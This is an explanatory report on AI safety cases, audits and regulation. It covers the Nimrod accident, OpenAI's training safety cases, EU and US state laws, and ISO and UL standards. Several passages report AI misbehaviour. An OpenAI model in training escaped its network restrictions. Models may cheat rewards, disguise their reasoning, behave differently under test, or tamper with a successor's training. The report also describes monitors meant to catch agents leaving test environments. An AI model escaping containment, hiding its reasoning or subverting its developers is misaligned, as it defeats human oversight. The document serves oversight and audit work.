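Suppose that reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five goals in the infant case, and that the top goal holds only if all five do. If the doubts are independent, the reviewers' confidence in all five together is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

or 77%. Doubts are rarely independent, though. A shortage of nurses would delay both the examinations and the routine checks. One limit holds however the doubts are connected. Each goal has a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of those chances, which is 25%. The reviewers can therefore be at least 75% confident in the whole. At the other extreme, if the same flaw would make all five goals false together, the figure stays at 95%.

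These percentages describe the reviewers' belief in the claims. They don't mean that the alarm fails 23% of infants.

To be 95% confident overall, the reviewers would need about 99% confidence in each of the five goals. With 20 goals at 95% each, overall confidence is 36% if the goals are independent, and the guaranteed minimum is zero. The calculation also assumes that the list of goals is complete, and four goals seemed enough until a reviewer thought of silent alarms. If the reviewers are 90% sure that nothing else is missing, overall confidence for five independent goals falls from 77% to 70%, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 65%.

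In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Proponents had usually offered an example in which their technique gave a sensible answer, rather than an experiment or a study of past systems. When Graydon and Holloway altered the examples, every technique gave implausible answers. They concluded that the techniques need validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

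Simply multiplying the confidence in each goal can mislead too. An author who merges the five goals into one and calls it 95% certain appears to have a stronger case than an author who separates them, although the alarm is the same. The inputs also differ in quality, since the detection rate comes from 40 counted cases, whereas confidence that nurses will keep up their checks is mostly a judgement about people. The result is therefore more useful for warning reviewers about combined doubt than for deciding whether a case passes. A reviewer who sees 95% shrink to 77% has a reason to ask which of the five doubts would be easiest to reduce.

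### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, and that modifications over the years had created this danger. In his view, a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

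Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for more than 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The analysts underestimated the fire hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began. QinetiQ endorsed the work without having read BAE's reports.

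In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson criticizes safety cases in general because people are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what they already think. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will mostly collect evidence that it is. She would rather have the engineer try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysts do.

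The Nimrod accident fits this criticism well, but one accident cannot show that the format causes the bias. The people involved trusted the aircraft before anyone began writing the safety case, and they might have neglected a hazard analysis just as badly. Thomas and Young's audit found that engineers had skipped most of STPA, which suggests that other methods can also be reduced to paperwork.

### Replies to the charge of bias

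Haddon-Cave recommended that organisations keep the safety case but write it themselves, make it short, and call it a "risk case", to keep their attention on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues. The idea has come back in AI, where one influential paper suggests that reviewers examine a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but a second document that argues the opposite side might still be useful.

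Other engineers build the doubts into the argument. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose that confidence should grow as people identify and remove reasons for doubt, rather than as favourable evidence accumulates. On this view, a thousand more successful test runs add no confidence if the doubt is that the tests cover the wrong conditions. If the Nimrod safety case had been written this way, every open hazard would have appeared as an unanswered doubt beneath the top claim, where a reader could hardly have missed it.

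Authors still choose which doubts to write down, and they may choose the ones they know how to answer, so someone outside the team has to add others. Being called an independent adviser isn't enough, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows, so an auditor should look for changes that resulted from a challenge. In the infant case, one reviewer's challenge led to a lower detection figure, and another's led to an added goal. An auditor should be suspicious of a case with 40 defeaters that were all answered without changing anything.

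A case also has to change with its system. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a document that people develop from the start of design until they retire the system. The safety engineer Tim Kelly complained in 2008 about "shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens once the regulator has accepted them. Safety performance indicators help because when one goes outside its limit, the owner knows which part of the argument to reopen. Nobody appears to have shown in a controlled trial that any of these measures reduces bias, but they at least leave records that an auditor can inspect.

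### Templates for AI safety cases

Lee and colleagues doubt that the traditional safety case suits AI without changes. The builders of an aircraft control system start from a specification, show that the system meets it, and can rely on the result until the design changes. Developers of a large AI model discover many of its abilities only after training. They often also lack correct answers to test against, so they argue that the new system is no worse than whatever people used before, which may never have been certified. The infant case has this weakness because, if the ward used to examine infants late, an alarm could meet the definition of "acceptably safe" while infants still waited just as long.

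Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and acknowledge that the types overlap. They also provide patterns, which are ready-made pieces of argument for recurring problems such as comparison without correct answers, frequent updates, and decisions about how much risk to accept. They apply the approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. They imagine three pieces of infrastructure to support the templates: a builder that would help developers write the case, a validator that government bodies or accredited outsiders would use to check it, and a registry that would store approved versions.

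Shared templates would make cases easier to compare, and a regulator who has read 20 of them would quickly notice an empty section. But templates would also make it easier to fill every section without thinking. The builder would update a case automatically after each test, which keeps the figures current but could leave an old argument attached to new results. In the infant case, software could have replaced 34 with 31, but a person still had to notice that the goal of 70% no longer held.

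### A critique from safety engineers

Researchers usually justify AI safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use, and they think this is the main problem with AI safety cases.

They are most concerned about the omission of the period before release. In much of the AI literature, the evidence that a finished model is safe to deploy is that tests failed to find dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes on engines, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. For an AI model, the earlier decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people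 cannot read.

They also disagree with other researchers' suggestion that arguments from an organisation's culture and training matter only for low-capability systems. They think the reverse may be true, because the developer of a powerful and opaque model depends more on careful staff. The coding-agent study gives some support to this, since it describes drifting exceptions and overloaded reviewers.

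Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different complaint. He argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the rubber-stamp version. This is a fair account of the ideal, but the Nimrod case came from an industry with long experience of safety engineering, so AI companies can't expect to avoid paper safety just by borrowing that industry's methods.

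Lee and colleagues stress what is new about AI, and Feakins and colleagues stress what carries over, but the two positions are compatible in practice. A developer can record why it chose the training data, who reviewed the risks and what would have made it stop, even though it can't specify everything a model will learn.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. Eight days later, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which addresses the period before release. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous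 about AI as about aviation or nuclear power.

The technical part of the proposal covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the measures. Developers would clean up the training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. They would keep a model's written reasoning away from the software that grades it, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise its thinking. They would also let partly trained versions of the model attack the test environment to find its gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them.

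The governance part gives an auditor more to examine. According to IT之家's Chinese report, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Staff would also write dissents in a "pre-mortem", where they imagine that the project has failed and explain why. An auditor could ask for the dissents from the last three runs, the managers' replies, and records of any vetoed runs.

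In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it did all this. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The infant case had a similar problem with enumeration, since its four goals were sound but left out the nurses' routine checks. An auditor should ask which claim each of OpenAI's safeguards supports and how much risk the company would accept, because listing safeguards doesn't by itself make an argument for safety.

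The September guidelines covered only training, not deployment, the reverse of the gap that Feakins and colleagues had criticised. By November, OpenAI had widened its scope. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

OpenAI also said that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, and that it can now stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. The 35-second figure is useful evidence for only a narrow claim, because it excludes the delays before the instruction that the coding-agent study identified.

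Outsiders will test some of the claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that assessments by four outside organisations will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could subvert their developers' intentions without anyone noticing. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
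- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it while employees used them.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The four claims are not independent, so assigning 95% to each and multiplying, which gives 81%, would not produce a sound overall figure. If a model can hide its reasoning, finding no attempted subversion in company records is much weaker evidence that none took place, and a clean test result is somewhat weaker evidence too. How confident Apollo can be in the second and third claims therefore depends heavily on the fourth, so it makes sense to test detectability early.

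## What laws and standards require auditors to examine

OpenAI introduced safety cases voluntarily and could drop them. None of the laws discussed here requires a safety case by name, but all of them require developers to produce some of its contents. For each law, an auditor can ask which harms it covers, where it draws the system boundary, which records it requires, who examines them, who sees the result, what follows a bad finding, and when the duty starts. The answers show what legislators have required, but can't yet show whether anyone is safer, because many of the duties have not started.

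### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly by its use. Its "high-risk" category includes listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after the sale, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand.

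This resembles a hazard analysis, but Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users. The vendor of a sepsis alarm would have to consider a confusing alert or a bad muting rule, but not a night shift with too few nurses. The hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, appoint trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The vendor and the hospital could each meet their duties without anyone analysing the software and the ward as one system. The Act narrows this gap somewhat by requiring providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use and to design them so that the people overseeing them can guard against over-reliance.

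The required technical documentation would be useful to an auditor who starts from hazards. It describes the design choices, training data, test results, human oversight and later changes, and the provider must keep it for ten years.

The Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own work and signs a declaration. An outside organisation, called a notified body, examines some biometric systems and products such as medical devices. Regulators can demand the documentation later and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

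An amendment postponed these duties in July 2026, days before the first were due to start, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. The duties now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. All providers must document their models and give other companies the information they need to build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

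The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. Before release, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining, with evidence, why the remaining risk is acceptable. This report is the closest equivalent to a safety case in these laws.

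The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searches and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but an auditor should check how hard the company looked. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act.

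### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models and respond to incidents. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using models inside the company every three months, unless they agree on another schedule.

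Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, describe the reasoning. Companies know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better laws later. The report says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess AI. (Two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

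New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither state requires an outside audit, although advocates had pushed for that requirement in both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

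These laws cover only the most severe harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a general-purpose model gave bad medical advice that contributed to one death in each of 200 towns. The total would be four times the threshold, but each death would be a separate incident. An auditor who checks only what SB 53 requires could therefore miss the kind of harm suggested by Bean and colleagues' trial with symptom chatbots.

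### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Its law, SB 315, is otherwise very similar to the other two laws (DLA Piper, 2026). Incident reporting and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

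According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. The developer must also give the auditor access to reasonably necessary materials. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report.

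It is less clear what the auditor should examine. These firms, which all sell services to companies or governments affected by such laws, describe the audit differently. McDermott writes that the auditor checks compliance with the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers more narrowly to the requirements for the framework, while Crowell & Moring describes an examination of the model's risks and the measures against them. Checking compliance alone would show whether the company kept its promises, but the auditor would have to examine the risks to judge whether those promises were good enough.

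The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework and publish it, so the developer writes much of what the auditor will check. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because an auditor can count the responses to serious alerts that missed a promised 30-minute deadline but will struggle to find a violation if the framework only promises to respond "promptly". New York City's audit law for hiring tools avoids this problem by prescribing a calculation, but nobody has an equivalent formula for catastrophic risk.

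The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover, at least 15 times that share. A developer may worry more about publicity than the penalty, but it could leave embarrassing findings out of the high-level summary it writes.

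### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom approved two laws that regulate who may audit AI. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

The first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to explain their methods, show technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. They may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or lose their independence. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

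The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That definition alone would produce compliance audits, but the agency must also consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a system or model "in operation". The agency therefore has a reason to ask applicants for experience with deployed systems as well as benchmarks. Its working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, could recommend that auditors show how they trace a hazard through an organisation.

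The second law creates a public register of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Auditors must sign a statement that they followed the law, and may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules because an existing board already regulates them. That board knows a lot about auditor independence but may have little experience judging whether someone can test a language model.

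Illinois will therefore require its first audits at about the time California publishes its criteria, and a year before the register must open. Virginia is further behind. It has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified in favor of California's.

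### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". It describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review summarises:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.
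2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The second and third layers involve asking whether controls work, which is a better question than whether the company followed its own documents. The fourth provides a way to report findings to the board, which the US aviation rule doesn't. After the Hugging Face attack, an auditor following this design could have asked why warnings from May and June hadn't stopped the tests, and could have reported the findings to the directors.

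But the accord is voluntary. It has no penalties, doesn't define an independent auditor, sets no testing methods and doesn't require anyone to publish a report. It gives the board committee no instructions for handling a serious finding. Some signatories already had outside assessment agreements, and the accord doesn't specify whether those agreements satisfy it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire the firm that helped design its controls and have it examine only a few of them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications and accreditation she recommends. Her criticism is still correct, since the accord does not prohibit that arrangement. She also praises a new assurance product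 that retests AI agents every quarter. More frequent testing would help catch changes that an annual audit misses, although it also means more work for auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would put more of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It followed a discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared that draft with the state laws.

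According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would require every large developer to have its compliance audited annually. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would continually assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, and could see unredacted records at any time.

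The safeguards would be adequate only if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test for a safety assessor, because a verifier who doubted that anyone could contain a model might still have to approve it if its expected benefits were large enough. The people at risk may also not be the ones who benefit. Safety engineers weigh costs against risks too, but they first check whether the controls enforce a safety constraint.

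The bill is clearer about what happens after a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or up to 90 days under a renewable final order. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it.

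None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte and that her version adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

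| Text | Harms | Boundary | Main records | Examiner | Who sees the result | After a bad finding | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Health, safety, fundamental rights | One system in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | Technical documentation, logs | Often the provider itself; an outside body for some systems | Regulators, on request | Correction, withdrawal, fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
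| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm | The model and the provider's safeguards | Framework and model report, under the Code | AI Office; outside evaluators, under the Code | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Restriction, recall, fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | Frontier models and the developer's controls | Framework, model reports, internal-use summaries | No outside auditor required | The state; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
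| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm | As in California | Similar to California | No outside auditor required | The state; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic harm | As in California | Similar to California, plus an audit report | Outside auditor, every year | The state; a public summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits January 2028 |
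| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers; unintended access | Models in training and deployment, and company controls | None specified | Internal team and outside auditor | A board committee | The company fixes the problem; no penalty | Signed September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Catastrophic harm | Frontier models and the developer's controls | Framework, audit report, incident reports | Annual auditor; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Regulators; the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million a day; emergency suspension | Not law |

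### Management standards and safety arguments

The laws leave open what an AI audit should measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said legislators must decide this first. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Existing standards can help with both problems, but they measure very different things.

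ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation decides which activities the system covers, sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what it finds. A certification body then checks whether the organisation does these things. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the certification bodies, including how competent their auditors must be and how much time an audit needs. This partly answers Fiefia, because a separate accreditation body can examine a certifier that is too lenient with its clients.

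UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case that covers the product, its maintenance and its surroundings, including the behaviour of other road users. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting, included long lists of topics that developers must either address or explain why they left out. Such a list might have helped Uber before the crash in Tempe, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so the assessor has to judge whether the safety case is convincing.

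ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out what the AI component must do to prevent them, and argue from data, tests and monitoring that it does so. The standard extends two older ones, one for faults in a car's electronics and another for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. If the engineers miss one of the vehicle's hazards, the component can meet every requirement and still contribute to an accident.

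| Standard | What the assessor examines | Usual assessor | Who sees the result | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, within a scope it chooses | Certification body | The company; customers usually see only the certificate | Correction by a deadline, or no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certification body's competence and impartiality | Accreditation body | The certification body; the public can usually check its status | Correction, or loss of accreditation |
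| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Independent assessor, who may work for the same company | The company and anyone it chooses to show | The developer revises the design or the argument |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The safety argument for an AI component | Reviewers within the vehicle's safety process | The car maker and its suppliers | The engineers revise the component, data or requirements |

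All four are voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires them.

### A certified company with an uncontrolled hazard

Suppose the vendor of a sepsis alarm seeks certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and defines the scope as "development and support of the sepsis model". Its risk assessment includes false alerts, and its remedy is a guide that helps hospitals set the alert threshold. The vendor promises to answer complaints within ten working days, and its managers review the figures every quarter.

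A hospital complains to its vendor that 24 of every 25 sepsis alerts are false. The vendor replies on the eighth day and attaches the guide. The certification auditor selects this complaint, sees that the reply was on time, and finds the quarterly minutes and staff training records in order, so she reports no departures from the standard. Meanwhile, nurses have stopped opening the alerts, and patients developing sepsis are waiting for someone to assess them.

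A more demanding auditor could ask whether any hospital had fewer false alerts after reading the guide, since the standard requires the vendor to consider effects on people and to check that its measures work. But the vendor sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and if it measures success by response times, its records will look fine. An auditor who relied on them would make a mistake similar to that of the inspectors at Moerdijk, who checked Shell's documented procedures without asking what prevented a runaway reaction.

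UL 4600 wouldn't apply to this alarm, but an assessor could borrow its approach and require the vendor and hospital to support the claim that staff assess flagged patients in time. The guide and the reply to the complaint don't support it, and the hospital's records of dismissed alerts contradict it.

### The case for process standards

A hospital might use 60 AI tools, most of which write letters or arrange appointments, and it can't afford a detailed safety case for each one. A management standard gives it an affordable way to list them all, find the few that could seriously hurt someone and decide who is responsible for each.

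Safety cases also depend on good management. The evidence register for the infant alarm was useful only because someone logged the change to version 2.2 and someone else compared it with the date of the trial. Without a management system that records such changes, an assessor who had approved an excellent argument for Uber's two-person test crews might never have learned that the second person had gone.

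Another advantage of process standards is that they can cover hazards nobody has thought of yet. A duty to keep looking for hazards and respond to complaints still applies when models gain new abilities, while a list of required tests goes out of date. The National Law Review similarly suggests that the accord's requirement for effective controls may stay useful longer than detailed rules for building a model. Process standards are also easier to apply consistently, because two certifiers can agree more easily on whether a company held its annual management review than on whether a safety argument is convincing.

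Standards that require safety arguments can also fail, as the Nimrod case shows. But a management certificate doesn't support a claim that a particular product is safe, although customers may think it does. A buyer who receives a certificate should read its scope, choose a serious hazard and ask the company to trace it from the risk assessment to a control and then to records from the past month. For the sepsis alarm, those records would have to come from the ward, which the vendor's certificate doesn't cover.

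## Audits inside AI companies

A buyer can ask a hospital ward for records of how a sepsis alarm performed last month, but the equivalent records at a company that trains AI models are mostly secret. They include transcripts of what the models did during training, alerts from monitoring software, and how staff responded to each alert. The company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outsiders who test the finished product see neither these records nor the internal use.

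Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests shortly before release can miss dangers. A model could do serious damage while only employees have access to it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo was preparing to work inside AI companies when it published this argument, so it stood to benefit from it. But OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because the early warnings were internal alerts that no outsider could see.

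Other evidence exists only in minutes, emails and people's memories. Minutes can show who approved a training run and which risks they knew about. An engineer may have objected and lost the argument, and the company may have left the objection out of every document it shows to outsiders. Testing Uber's software would not have revealed the manager's email that warned executives before the crash in Tempe.

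### An internal audit in five stages

Several years before outsiders began auditing inside AI companies, researchers had worked out how a company could audit itself. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google, observed that most audits of algorithms took place after release, when harm might already have happened. They drew on practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance to design an audit that a company's own staff could carry out before launch.

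| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Examine the intended use and who could be harmed | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built the system and interview them | Map of the people involved, interview transcripts, FMEA |
| Collecting artifacts | Gather the records that the developers should have kept | Checklist, datasheets for the data, model cards for the models |
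| Testing | Try to make the system fail and rank the risks | Results of adversarial tests, chart of risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan remedies | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report |

The design history file, borrowed from the medical device industry, collects the documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct how the team made its decisions. The company then decides whether to launch, and Raji and colleagues accept that it may decide not to. They illustrate the method with two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens families for child abuse. The examples make the procedure clear, but they can't show that a real company would follow it or that it would find more hazards than an ordinary review.

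The order of the stages suits an auditor who starts from hazards, because the auditors consider harm and talk to people before they test anything. The framework shares two weaknesses with other methods. It relies on FMEA, which Khlaaf considers too narrow on its own for software, and it measures a product against the company's own principles, so vague principles make the audit easier to pass. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and find it hard to stay objective.

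### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors examine AI companies with an insider's access. The proposal covers companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best, and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. For each, auditors would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need governance records, staff interviews and details of how the company trains its models and divides up its computing power.

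Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of one system over a fixed period to continuous verification of a whole company. If a company claimed that its monitors catch any agent that leaves its test environment, auditors at level 1 could test the monitoring software but would largely have to accept the company's description of where it runs. At level 2, they would see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. They could read the alert logs, interview the on-call staff, and look for computers that the monitors don't cover.

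Auditors at level 3 would assume even less. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, which in this example means establishing that nobody had edited the logs or hidden a group of unmonitored computers. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, as a baseline for all these companies, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

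They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to expire when any of those assumptions stops being true, just as the entries in the infant alarm's register became outdated when the software changed. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or incident, and use automated checks for anything that changes daily.

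Readers can use the levels to judge how far to trust an audit. Nobody has tested whether a level 2 audit finds more hazards than a level 1 audit of the same company. Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, another AI research nonprofit, and all three organizations have since agreed to carry out assessments of this kind. These co-authors know the practical obstacles better than most people, but they also stand to benefit from demand for such work.

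### From test access to a desk in the building

Outside testers used to get much less access. OpenAI has let some of them try early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, cyberattack, laboratory planning and long autonomous tasks. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received remote access to two versions of the model and its unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. None of this would let an auditor check the questionnaire answers against the company's records.

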